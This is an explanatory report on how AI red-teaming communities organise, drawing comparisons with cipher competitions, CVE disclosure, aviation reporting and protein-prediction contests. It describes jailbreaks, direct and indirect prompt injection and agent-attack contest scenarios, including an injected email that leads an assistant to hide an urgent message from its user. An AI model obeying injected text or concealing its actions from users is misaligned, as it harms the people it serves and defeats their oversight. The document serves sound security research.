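# Organising research communities for AI red-teaming

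## What AI red-teaming is and why testers organise

AI red-teaming means deliberately probing an AI system to find behaviour that its developer or users would not want. Red-teamers may be contractors, academics, civil servants, volunteers or employees of the company that built the system. Most work by prompting, which means they type a request to a model, study the answer and adjust the next request. They look for behaviour ranging from insults and false statements to leaked personal data and help with weapons.

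AI red-teaming has no settled definition. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 described it as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, often in a controlled setting and with the developer's help. That description fits a company's own team much better than a volunteer who tests a public chatbot without asking anyone. *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), draws on a workshop that the center held in December 2024. Participants generally agreed that red-teaming uses adversarial methods, and acknowledged that it had no established best practices. CSET also stresses that a red team can prove that a weakness exists, but that finding nothing does not prove that the system is safe. This is one reason the number and variety of testers matter, since each new tester may look where the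 others did not.

### Where the term comes from

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in red-teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game used by the Prussian army in the early nineteenth century, in which blue pieces represented Prussia and red pieces the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency (NSA) applied the idea to computing in the 1980s, when independent evaluators began to attack classified systems as an intruder would. In a 1997 exercise called Eligible Receiver 97, an NSA red team simulated attacks on American military networks and critical infrastructure using only publicly available tools and off-the-shelf equipment. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on hidden backdoors in AI systems, cites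 the exercise as a precedent for government-led testing because it exposed serious weaknesses even with such limited resources.

In these settings red teams examined the whole organisation, including its people and procedures, as well as looking for technical holes. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from penetration testing, in which specialists measure how far an attacker could exploit a given target. Established red teams argue the best case against a prevailing view, act out an adversary or a disaster, or probe a live system for weaknesses.

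AI red-teaming has mostly kept the probing part of traditional red-teaming. Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018 and expanded its work from security holes to include offensive and false output. In 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, Google DeepMind used one language model to write test cases for another, OpenAI had experts examine its image generator DALL·E 2, and Anthropic hired crowdworkers and let them decide what counted as harmful. In August 2023, volunteers organised a public contest at DEF CON, a large hacker conference, to test models from eight developers.

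A security professional told Singh and colleagues that the security community gets "really salty" when people who work on fairness or ethics use the word "red-teaming". Majumdar and colleagues make the more substantial complaint that red-teaming began as a way to question a plan before anyone carried it out, whereas AI companies mostly test finished models in isolation from the products and people around them. The complaint is reasonable, because an assistant with access to a user's email can fail in ways that the model alone cannot. Some practitioners agree. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), in which Microsoft's team describes its own work, treats realistic attacks on complete systems as the core of the job.

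### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and success rates

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce output that its rules forbid. Suppose a public library runs a chat assistant with a rule against revealing how novels end. A reader asks for a bedtime story with the same detective, suspects and crime as a novel, and the assistant writes one that gives away the novel's ending.

Prompt injection is an instruction that makes an AI system depart from its assigned task. NIST (2025), the American national standards institute, publishes a taxonomy and glossary of attacks on machine learning. It recognises two types of prompt injection, which IBM's *How AI can be hacked with prompt injection* explains. In a direct injection, the user types the instruction. For example, a user tells a translation tool to write a limerick instead, and it does. In an indirect injection, the instruction is in material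 that the system reads for the user. For example, a cook asks an assistant to summarise a recipe page, a hidden line on the page tells AI systems to praise pineapple, and the summary praises pineapple. The cook may never see the line. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (2025) notes that indirect injection exposes far more when a system can use tools than in a simple chat, because a system with tools may act on what it reads.

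Specialists dispute the boundary between jailbreaking and prompt injection. One edition of NIST's taxonomy placed jailbreaking under direct prompt injection. The programmer Willison called this a misclassification in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. The distinction seems worth keeping, because a jailbreak defeats a rule about what a model may produce, while an injection can divert a system to a task that no rule forbids, such as writing a limerick. Teams that file the same finding under different names will also have trouble comparing their results.

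The attack success rate is the share of attacks that work. If red-teamers send the library's assistant twenty different requests for an ending and five succeed, the rate is 25%. A person or program, known as the judge, decides which answers count as successes. The rate also depends heavily on what counts as one attack. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a calculation. If a request works once in a hundred tries, a tester who sends it once has a 1% chance of success, while a tester who may send it 392 times and needs only one success has a chance of 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%, against the same model. The number 392 comes from a published comparison in which one attack method drew 392 responses to each request and its rival drew one.

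An attack found on one model transfers if it also works on another. The bedtime story, for example, transfers if it also works on a second library's assistant, which runs on a different company's model.

### A survey of early practice

By 2023 governments and companies were promising red-teaming without agreeing on what it involved. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues studied what people were doing under that name. They gathered six exercises from public reports and news stories: Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on Gopher, Anthropic's exercises on two versions of Claude, and the DEF CON contest. They then searched scholarly databases for terms such as "red-teaming" and "jailbreak", followed up related work, and classified 104 research papers. They also read the public comments NIST had collected on the subject.

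Feffer and colleagues found little agreement about the purpose of red-teaming. One exercise looked for risks to national security, but most asked testers to look for "harmful" behaviour in general. The research papers focused more on what Feffer and colleagues call dissentive risks, such as hate speech, whose definition and gravity people dispute. Sixty-nine papers dealt only with these, while just 19 dealt only with consentive risks, such as leaks of private data, which people agree a working system should never produce. Feffer and colleagues thought the focus on dissentive risks was a poor use of effort, because disputed output may be acceptable in some contexts.

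The scope of testing varied just as widely. In two cases, developers reported six or seven months of testing before release. Crowdworkers and conference visitors spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, and the visitors could complete only one task. Testers who were short of time focused on areas where harmful output was easy to produce, so harder areas may have gone untested.

The organisers of only three of the six exercises published examples of the bad behaviour they found, and only one group released its full set of 38,961 attacks. None disclosed the full cost. Testers found problems in every exercise, but no developer withheld a model as a result.

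The sample of six cases is small, and Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that they could study only what companies chose to disclose. The survey is therefore weak evidence of what happened inside those companies, but it is better evidence of how much an outsider could learn, which was too little to compare one exercise with another. Feffer and colleagues proposed questions for future organisers, including which version of the model the team will test, why each member is on the team, who may read the report and who must fix the problems found.

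CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) reported from that year's DEF CON that the meaning of "AI red-teaming" had become somewhat clearer, but that questions remained about how to do it. Exercises still differ greatly in form. The review in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) covers manual exercises with fewer than 100 red-teamers and others with 1,000 or more. Some red-teamers work alone and others in teams, and the instructions they receive also vary.

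### Who does the testing

Company teams have the best access to a model. They can examine it before release and know how its safeguards work, but they are also the least independent testers. Feffer and colleagues point out that an internal team may never recommend blocking a release, because doing so would conflict with its employer's interests, while outsiders who might recommend it usually have no power to enforce that advice.

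Contractors sell time and specialist skill. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, describes red-teaming as a ubiquitous commercial service that clients weaken by giving the team too few resources, restricting what it may attack, or having no way to make anyone fix what it finds. An outside firm can, however, test competing products with the same prompts. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports such a comparison by the contractor Scale AI, which used 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, gave a violating answer to 44% of them. Every closed frontier model did so for under 16%, and the best two for under 1%. The article also advertises Scale's services, since the company sells this kind of testing, but it is hard to explain so wide a gap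 by that commercial interest.

University labs are freer to publish, and academics advance their careers by publishing. The labs usually have less access, often no more than a paying customer gets, and they seldom know what a company's own testers have already tried. Feffer and colleagues add that outsiders find it harder to run comparable exercises when the costs are undisclosed, and that if those costs are large, only the companies may be able to afford such exercises.

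Government institutes include Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and an American centre at NIST, called CAISI until autumn 2026 and now CAISSI. A government can add knowledge of how hostile states operate, which other testers rarely have. According to *AI Integrity*, conventional security teams know how to break into infrastructure but typically lack expertise in attacks on machine-learning models, while specialists in those attacks may lack a state's tradecraft. A government institute could bring these skills together, but tests that draw on secret knowledge are hard to publish.

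Volunteers can test in large numbers, in many languages and with unfamiliar ways of thinking, and no employer decides what they may say. But they have little time and only the access an ordinary user has, and some face legal risks.

### The case for and against organising

The main argument for organising is that attacks can transfer from one model to another. If an attack works on several companies' models, one team's finding matters to all of them, and a developer that relies on its own testers may be the last to learn of the problem. A guest on CyberScoop's September 2026 podcast episode *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* described jailbreaks found on small open-weight models that also worked on frontier systems. Organisers of prize competitions have measured how often attacks transfer.

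Secrecy also wastes effort, because a team that cannot see other teams' results cannot tell which of its own ideas are new. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much work they duplicate, because that work is secret, but participants from every background at the CSET workshop wanted more openness. One early attempt at openness was a Swiss pilot network in which companies and public research institutions were to disclose and fix problems together. Microsoft (2024) reported that 12 organisations, including IBM, Hugging Face and Zurich Insurance, had joined by mid-January that year.

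Testers also organise to improve coverage. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes the main aim of red-teaming as a comprehensive view of a system's "harm surface", meaning all the ways in which it could do damage. No single team can achieve that. Microsoft has one of the longest-established red teams in the industry, and Siva Kumar (2025) reports in *An inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team* that its members speak 17 languages. Yet in July 2026 Microsoft conceded that many of the highest-risk failures call for specialist, linguistic or regional knowledge that no internal team can fully replicate, and it announced an External Red Team Alliance to find that knowledge elsewhere.

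Coordination also has drawbacks, because shared methods can narrow the search. Singh and colleagues observe that military red teams deliberately work outside an institution's normal procedures, and argue that standardisation would threaten their ability to catch biased or mistaken decisions. Feffer and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem, in which specific instructions steer testers towards risks the organisers have already thought of, although testers with no instructions may miss the risks that matter in real use. Hicks, Guest and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring red teaming to identify new and emerging risks*, advised lawmakers not to build mandates around red-teaming or any other single method.

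*AI Security Priorities*, by contrast, calls for common specifications for tests against the most capable attackers, because without them a weak exercise can create a false sense of security. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, since a specification could set the team's resources, its permissions and the client's duty to make repairs, and still leave the choice of attacks to the testers.

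Shared attacks can also help attackers. An attack that transfers is valuable to criminals and developers alike because it works on systems its finder never tested. *AI Integrity* proposes a compromise for government-led tests, in which the results stay classified and participating companies receive anonymised lessons. However, a company that receives only the lessons cannot rerun the attack to check its repair, and the public cannot check either the results or the repairs.

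Feffer and colleagues found that the weaknesses researchers reported to companies had mostly persisted. In one rare exception they name, OpenAI changed ChatGPT after researchers published an attack they had first reported to the company 90 days earlier. One case is weak evidence, but it suggests that keeping an attack private does not by itself protect users, and that a research community has to decide when to publish the weaknesses it reports.

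Red-teaming communities use contests to give outsiders a reason to attack AI systems. For example, the security company Gray Swan relaunched its contest in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). Rules define what testers look for and what judges count. Collections of attack data let one team reuse what another has found, and testers use reporting channels to tell the people who can fix flaws about them. Coordinating bodies bring rival companies and governments into shared arrangements. Testers meet and recruit at conferences and workshops. All of this needs money from companies, governments or donors.

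## How other fields organise people who look for flaws

Several fields organised the search for flaws long before AI companies took up red-teaming. Cryptographers hold open competitions in which rivals attack each other's designs. Software engineers give security bugs reference numbers and agree on when to publish them, airline crews report their own mistakes in confidence, and biologists test their prediction methods on proteins whose structures are still unpublished. People who plan AI red-teaming often borrow from these arrangements, especially from software security, so it matters why they worked and whether the same conditions hold for AI.

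### Open competitions for ciphers

In 1977 the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that IBM had designed in consultation with the NSA. A cipher scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The reasons behind parts of the design stayed secret, and cryptographers suspected for years that the NSA had built in a weakness. By the 1990s computers were also becoming fast enough to try every possible DES key, and NIST decided to choose a replacement through a public process.

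According to NIST's *AES Development*, the agency announced its project to create the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) on 2 January 1997 and called for designs on 12 September. The winning design had to be public and royalty-free worldwide. In August 1998 NIST presented 15 candidates at a conference and asked the world's cryptographers to analyse them. Entrants had a reason to help, because breaking a rival's design improved their own chances. After hearing the presentation of Deutsche Telekom's cipher, Magenta, cryptographers at the conference, including some who had designed rival entries, worked out an attack on it in less than a day.

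After a second conference and a period of public comment, NIST cut the field to five finalists. It reported that the initial analysis had found no significant security vulnerabilities in them. A longer round of attacks ran until May 2000. NIST treated every paper proposed for the third conference as an official comment, so an analysis counted even if the conference had no room for it. On 2 October 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, designed by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2001) gives the reasons. The final standard appeared on 26 November 2001, almost five years after the first announcement.

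NIST had to convince foreign cryptographers that it would judge fairly. *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard*, a history of the competition, reports a rumour in Europe that IBM's entry would win because IBM was American and had worked with NIST on DES. The selection team decided to judge on merit, and thought a foreign winner would make the process more credible. Rijndael won largely because it ran well on everything from large computers to smart cards.

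The competition was less successful at predicting how the cipher would behave inside real products. NIST's analysts had thought that one common way of programming Rijndael, with tables of stored values, was safe from attackers who measure how long a computer takes to respond. In 2005 the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein recovered a key from a server by measuring its response times. Programmers had to change the software around the cipher, but not the cipher itself. Majumdar and colleagues complain of a similar gap in AI red-teaming, saying that companies test models in isolation from the products that contain them.

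In 2016 NIST began another large competition, for cryptographic methods that could withstand a future quantum computer. It started with 69 submissions. *Status Report on the First Round* (Alagic, Alperin-Sheriff and colleagues, 2019) lists the 26 that survived that round: 17 for encryption and exchanging keys, and 9 for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. By the third round, 15 were left. These included two schemes that later became famous for failing: Rainbow, a signature scheme, which was a finalist, and SIKE, a scheme for exchanging keys, which was an alternate (Moody, Alagic and colleagues, 2020, *Status Report on the Second Round*).

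In February 2022 Ward Beullens, a researcher at IBM in Zurich, published an attack that recovered a Rainbow key in a weekend on a laptop, for the smallest key size its designers had proposed. Beullens had earlier helped design LUOV, another signature candidate, which dropped out after a team including one of Rainbow's designers attacked it.

SIKE lasted longer, and that July NIST's *Third Round Status Report* advanced it to a fourth round of study. Within weeks, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium broke its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. They used a 1997 theorem by the mathematician Ernst Kani, from a branch of geometry that few cryptographers knew well.

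Both breaks count in the competition's favour, because they came before NIST had standardised either scheme. But SIKE had by then survived three rounds of public scrutiny over more than four years, and the idea that broke it came from mathematics that most of the specialists studying it did not use. That supports recruiting red-teamers with unusual knowledge as well as recruiting more of them. NIST published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024, none of them based on the broken schemes, and has continued the competition for signatures. The Quantum Insider's *NIST Advances Nine Post-Quantum Signature Algorithms to Third Round* (2026) reports that nine more designs moved forward in May 2026.

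An open procedure seems to matter more than the host's reputation. In 2006 NIST approved Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that the NSA had promoted, without an open competition. A year later two Microsoft cryptographers showed that whoever chose its constants could have given themselves a back door. NIST withdrew it only in 2014, after leaked NSA documents renewed the suspicion.

### Numbering and disclosing software flaws

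Software flaws usually come to light one at a time, after release, because companies do not usually invite the public to attack a product before they sell it. Somebody then has to pass the flaws on. In November 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, disabled thousands of computers, and their administrators had no common place to exchange warnings or repairs. The Pentagon's research agency responded by funding the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.

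A person who finds a flaw can report it to CERT, whose staff contact the affected companies and help everyone agree on a publication date. Telling the developers first and publishing after an agreed time is called coordinated disclosure. CERT's help is most useful when a flaw affects products from dozens of companies, since a lone researcher would struggle even to identify them all.

Coordinated disclosure needs a deadline, because otherwise a company can postpone a repair indefinitely by asking the finder to keep quiet. In 2000 CERT adopted a default of 45 days, after which it would normally publish whether or not a patch existed. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for bugs in Google's and other companies' software, chose 90 days when it began in 2014. A deadline gives the finder more bargaining power but risks exposing users whose supplier has been slow. Governments now promote coordinated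 disclosure. CISA (the US cybersecurity agency), the NSA, and partners in Japan, Britain and the Netherlands have issued joint advice on it (Jamison, 2026, *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*).

Software security also needed common names for its flaws. In the 1990s competing security tools gave the same flaw different names, so customers could not tell whether two products had detected the same flaw. In 1999 MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, started the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list. Each record contains a number for the flaw, a short description, the affected products and links to further information. To keep up with demand, MITRE let hundreds of other organisations assign numbers, including software companies that number the flaws in their own products. Those companies know their products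 best, but they also have an interest in how serious a flaw sounds.

The CVE list has grown quickly, and its quality has not kept up. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reports more than 67,000 new records in 2026 by mid-September. *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) gives a forecast of 96,000 for the full year and attributes the growth to AI-assisted research. Tom Alrich, who leads a working group on software identifiers, told Starks that a large and growing share of new records do not identify the affected software in machine-readable form. A company with thousands of programs then has to check by hand whether a flaw affects it. Caitlin Condon of the security firm VulnCheck added that the programme could already measure much of its own quality but does not publish the figures. AI tools can produce flaw reports about AI systems just as quickly, so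 a shared register of AI flaws could have the same problems early on.

The more alarming failure was over funding. The US government has always been CVE's sole funder, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads*. In April 2025 MITRE warned that its contract was about to lapse. KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025) reported that the website would stay up but MITRE would add no new records after 16 April. Security tools and national databases around the world depend on those records. CISA reversed course a day later and extended the contract, worth $57.8 million, by 11 months to March 2026, according to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE*.

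CISA and MITRE have since renegotiated the contract. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) cites sources who say that CVE used to compete for whatever was left in CISA's budget and now has a protected line. Minutes of the CVE Board (2026) from January also record that there would be no funding cliff in March, but they note that a member again asked to see the contract and the programme's secretariat could not provide it. The board has 24 members and mostly gives advice, while MITRE takes the final decisions. CVE's income therefore looks safer than it did in 2025, but its advisers cannot check the terms of its funding.

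The scare also started a dispute over who should run the CVE list. Several board members set up a CVE Foundation. The Record reported that it wanted to move the list to a nonprofit with international oversight and several sources of funding. CISA replied that private hosts would face conflicts of interest and put shareholders ahead of national security. The European Union launched its own vulnerability database in May 2025. Pete Allor, who co-founded the foundation and sits on the board, told CSO Online that the new funding had made a break with CISA less attractive.

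Congress has considered making the arrangement permanent. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described a proposal to write CISA's role into law through the annual defence bill. Two months later, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that officials had warned that rigid rules could stop the programme from adapting.

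CISA's concern about conflicts of interest is reasonable. If software companies paid for the list, they would be funding the body that records their own faults, and so would AI developers who paid for a register of AI flaws. But a single public funder can halt the work by letting one contract expire. Several funders of different kinds would reduce both risks, though each would probably want a say in how the list is run.

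### Confidential reports in aviation

Outsiders can find flaws in a cipher or a program, but in aviation the people who know about a near miss are often the ones who caused it, and they may lose their licences if they admit it. On 1 December 1974 the crew of a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no channel for warning pilots at other airlines.

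The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, opened a safety reporting programme in 1975. It soon recognised that pilots would hesitate to report their errors to an agency that could punish them. NASA, which knew about aircraft and had no power over pilots' licences, agreed to receive the reports instead, and its Aviation Safety Reporting System started in 1976. The FAA provides most of the system's funding.

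Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others send NASA accounts of unsafe events. Analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, read each one and may call the sender with questions. They then remove everything that could identify the sender and return the part of the form with the sender's name, date-stamped as proof of filing. When a report describes an urgent hazard, such as a confusing chart, NASA alerts whoever can correct it. NASA also publishes a monthly newsletter and a searchable database of anonymous reports.

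Proof of filing can spare a person a penalty. The FAA may not use a report as evidence against the person who filed it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the penalty if the person filed a report within ten days and had a clean record for the previous five years. The violation must also have been inadvertent and must not reveal a lack of competence, so the FAA can still punish recklessness.

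The system cannot measure how common a problem is, because people choose whether to report. A sudden rise in reports may come from a new hazard, or from a newsletter article that reminded pilots of an old one. Analysts do not independently investigate most events, and they have time to process only some reports in full. NASA also cannot order repairs.

AI companies have many employees and contractors who see failures that outsiders never will, and a confidential channel run by a neutral host might reach them. The comparison with pilots is weaker for outside red-teamers. A regulator's promise of leniency can protect pilots who report their own errors, but it would not protect red-teamers from the company whose errors they expose. Pilots also have a strong personal motive to report, since they fly in the aircraft they are trying to make safer.

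### Blind tests of protein prediction

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists spent decades trying to predict the shape from the order of the amino acids. Many research groups published methods that did well on proteins whose shapes were already known, but this proved little because a group could adjust its method until it gave the right answers. In 1994 the biologist John Moult and colleagues started a blind contest called CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, which has taken place every two years since.

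CASP's organisers ask laboratories for proteins whose structures the laboratories have just worked out, or soon will, but have not published. The organisers give entrants only each protein's amino acid sequence. Each group submits its predicted shape by a deadline, and independent assessors compare it with the laboratory's result without knowing who made it. Everyone then meets to discuss the results, and the assessors publish their evaluations.

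The main score is simple enough for anyone to recompute. A program lays the predicted shape over the real one and measures the percentage of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The score is the average of the four percentages, so a prediction with 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% at the four distances scores 70. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of 92.4, and the organisers regarded about 90 as comparable to laboratory work.

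AlphaFold's result was so good that some organisers wondered about cheating. One of the assessors, Andrei Lupas, gave DeepMind the sequence of a protein whose structure his laboratory had failed to solve for ten years. AlphaFold's prediction let the laboratory make sense of its old measurements almost at once. Nobody had known the structure beforehand, so a leaked answer could not explain that success.

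CASP has weaknesses too. It depends on laboratories willing to hold back their discoveries, and its organisers have had to cancel targets when a structure became public early or a laboratory did not finish in time. After 2020 they also had to move to harder problems, such as groups of proteins that fit together, because the original task no longer separated the best entrants.

AI developers can train a model, deliberately or not, on benchmark items that are already public, which is the same problem CASP set out to solve. New, unpublished items and outside assessors would help. But a protein's shape stays the same however well people predict it, while AI developers change their models in response to attacks and attackers then change their methods. A good result in one round of AI red-teaming may therefore be weak evidence about the next.

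### Checking and repairing an AI flaw

Anyone can check a claim that a cipher is broken. Castryck and Decru published their program along with their paper, so doubters could run it and watch it recover the key. Most software bugs are almost as easy to confirm. An engineer follows the steps in the report, changes the code, and repeats the steps.

Language models usually fail only some of the time. Suppose the request for a bedtime story makes the library's assistant reveal the end of a novel once in every hundred tries. The library's supplier retrains the model, and a tester sends the request another hundred times and gets only refusals. If the retraining had changed nothing, the tester would still have about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of seeing a hundred refusals in a row. The tester would need 299 in a row to bring that chance below 5%. Even then, the result would apply only to that wording,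 and a reader might succeed by asking for a puppet show. The calculation also assumes that the model stays the same during testing, which an outsider often cannot confirm because companies update the models behind their services.

AI flaws are also harder to repair. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) points out that many well-known weaknesses in AI have no known fix. For more than a decade, researchers have studied small changes to a picture that make an image classifier mislabel it, with little progress towards a remedy. The developer of a flawed open-weight model cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. A disclosure deadline of 45 or 90 days presses a company to finish a patch, so it achieves less when nobody knows how to write one.

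Software engineers also face weaknesses they can't fully patch, though less often. Sinha and colleagues give two examples: Spectre, a family of weaknesses in modern processors that engineers consider impossible to patch in general, and the ageing protocol that directs traffic between the internet's networks. Companies block the specific attacks they know about and add further layers of defence. Sinha and colleagues suggest that AI red-teamers record an unpatchable weakness as a class and list each attack that exploits it separately. Software security already has a catalogue of general weakness types (CWE) and a separate list of specific flaws (CVE). Recording AI weaknesses this way would at least stop a company from declaring a weakness fixed because one version of an attack no longer works.

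People may also disagree about whether an AI system's behaviour counts as a failure. Software companies sometimes deny that a bug is a vulnerability, and CVE marks the records of such bugs as disputed, but those disputes are mostly about what an attacker could do. Many of the harms that Feffer and colleagues called dissentive, such as hateful language, involve disagreements over values. More testing will not settle those disagreements, so an organiser has to say who decides and by what standard.

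### Whether AI red-teaming belongs to cybersecurity

Sinha and colleagues argue that, despite these differences, AI red-teaming is a specialised branch of cyber red-teaming and should not be a separate profession. Cyber red teams test an organisation's computer systems by attacking them as a real attacker would. Sinha and colleagues point out that a chatbot or a self-driving car consists of one or more models inside a great deal of ordinary software, and that real attackers use whichever part is weakest. A team that tests only the model, or only the software around it, therefore does not imitate a real attacker.

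A review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on cyber red-teaming found that none of the cyber papers described a team attacking an AI component. All of the AI papers did, but none reported the preparatory stages that are routine in security work, such as agreeing terms with the client and scanning the system for weak points.

On the practical side, Sinha and colleagues argue that cybersecurity already has the agreements, tools and disclosure habits that AI red-teaming lacks. Before a test, a security team and its client agree on rules of engagement that set the scope, the legal protections and the arrangements for publishing. Security teams also share well-maintained tools, while much AI red-teaming software is unmaintained research code. Cybersecurity's disclosure habits might have prevented a failure in AI, where researchers found a way to extract training data from a model and told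 OpenAI, which patched it, but Google later released models with the same weakness. Sinha and colleagues add that cybersecurity has already adapted to the internet, cloud computing and connected household devices, and that extending its institutions would take fewer resources than building new ones.

The argument is strongest for AI agents that can read email, run programs or spend money, because their most dangerous failures combine a misled model with ordinary software permissions. But the evidence for it is limited. A review of published papers cannot show what company teams do in private, and Microsoft's team, for example, already attacks complete systems. Sinha and colleagues also report no trial in which a merged team found more than separate teams did. Several of them work at the Software Engineering Institute, the home of CERT, and CERT would have a larger role if AI flaws were handled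 through existing channels. That affiliation does not make them wrong, and it also means they know those channels well.

Their opponents hold that AI is fundamentally different from other software. They want separate centres to coordinate the disclosure of AI flaws and separate bug bounties with their own rules, and they fear that security procedures would impose the wrong structure on a field still changing quickly. Sinha and colleagues answer that attackers do not care whether a weakness belongs to the model or the software. They add that safe parts can combine into an unsafe system, so somebody has to examine the whole.

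That answer works less well when there is no attacker. A chatbot that encourages a depressed user to stop eating has harmed someone, even though nobody broke in, stole data or violated an access rule. Sinha and colleagues accept that traditional cyber red-teaming deals mainly with harm to organisations, and that AI also creates psychological and social risks outside that usual scope. They advise teams to consult psychologists and sociologists about these risks, and to offer support to testers who have to read disturbing material.

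Expert advice fills a gap in knowledge but doesn't change who controls the test. Sinha and colleagues propose that the host define the scope and desired outcomes, and that the red team prioritise the host's goals. This suits a bank that wants to know whether thieves can get in, because the bank loses money if they do. It suits a chatbot's users less well, because they bear the harm but have no part in the agreement. If the company leaves their problems out of the scope, a red team that follows the rules will not look for them.

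## Prize competitions for attacking AI models

A prize competition invites the public to attack AI models under set rules and pays those who succeed. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a contest imitates real attackers better than a fixed test does because participants, like real attackers, adapt to the defence they face.

Most of the published results come from the Arena, a contest website run by Gray Swan, a security company that also sells testing to AI developers. Gray Swan and its partners have written detailed papers on two of its contests, the Agent Red Teaming Challenge of spring 2025 and the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena of late 2025.

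### Earlier contests

HackAPrompt, held in 2023, was one of the first large contests. Participants worked through ten levels of increasing difficulty, and at most levels they had to make a model print a fixed phrase. Shorter prompts earned more points. A program could check for the phrase, so nobody had to decide whether an answer was harmful, but printing a harmless phrase is very different from the damage that developers worry about.

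In 2024 the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) hosted a capture-the-flag security contest. Teams first wrote defences to stop a model from revealing a secret piece of text, then attacked one another's defences. As in NIST's cipher competitions, entrants had a reason to break rival designs. Attackers got past every defence at least once.

A year later, LLMail-Inject was one of SaTML's four official competitions. It ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and let researchers develop indirect prompt injections against specific defences, according to Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025). Microsoft offered $10,000 to the top four teams, with $4,000 for the winner (*Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)*, 2024). Its scoring rules gave more points for harder levels.

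Gray Swan's first contest, in September 2024, offered $40,000 in prizes and asked entrants to jailbreak as many models as possible, as quickly as possible (Dziemian, *Ultimate Jailbreaking Championship 2024*). Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that entrants often jailbroke open models from Chinese laboratories within minutes. Models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but skilled participants could usually jailbreak them within about a day. Every company's models faced the same tasks, so the contest was a way to compare models as well as find attacks. Gray Swan kept this feature in its later contests.

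### How a competition works

The organisers start by writing scenarios. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the Agent Red Teaming Challenge, describes 44 of them. Each gives an AI agent a job and tools, and gives the participant a goal and detailed criteria for success. In one, the agent is a clerk with access to the medical records of 100 patients, and the participant has to obtain another patient's records. In another, the agent sells medicines and must not charge more than $35 for a vial of insulin, and the participant has to make it charge at least $350. The tools are simulated, so a successful attack harms nobody.

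That challenge allowed both direct and indirect attacks. The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), allowed only indirect ones and set a stricter condition for success. Each participant controlled one piece of material the agent would read, such as an email or a comment in a code file. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took a harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. For example, a user asks an assistant to look for urgent emails. The attacker wants the assistant to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so that the user misses the deadline.

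Next, the organisers hide the models' names, which stops participants from favouring or avoiding a particular company. In the 2025 challenge, each model had a code name, and anyone who tried to identify one risked disqualification. The later contest gave each participant a different set of names and listed the models alphabetically by those names. The website selected the first model on the list by default, so the default model varied at random between participants and no model received extra attacks because of its position.

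Some models stayed anonymous after the contest. Gray Swan (2025) published results for the Agent Red Teaming Challenge that identify seven of the 22 models only by code names, at their developers' request. Readers can see, for instance, that one of these models failed more often than GPT-4o, but they cannot tell who developed it.

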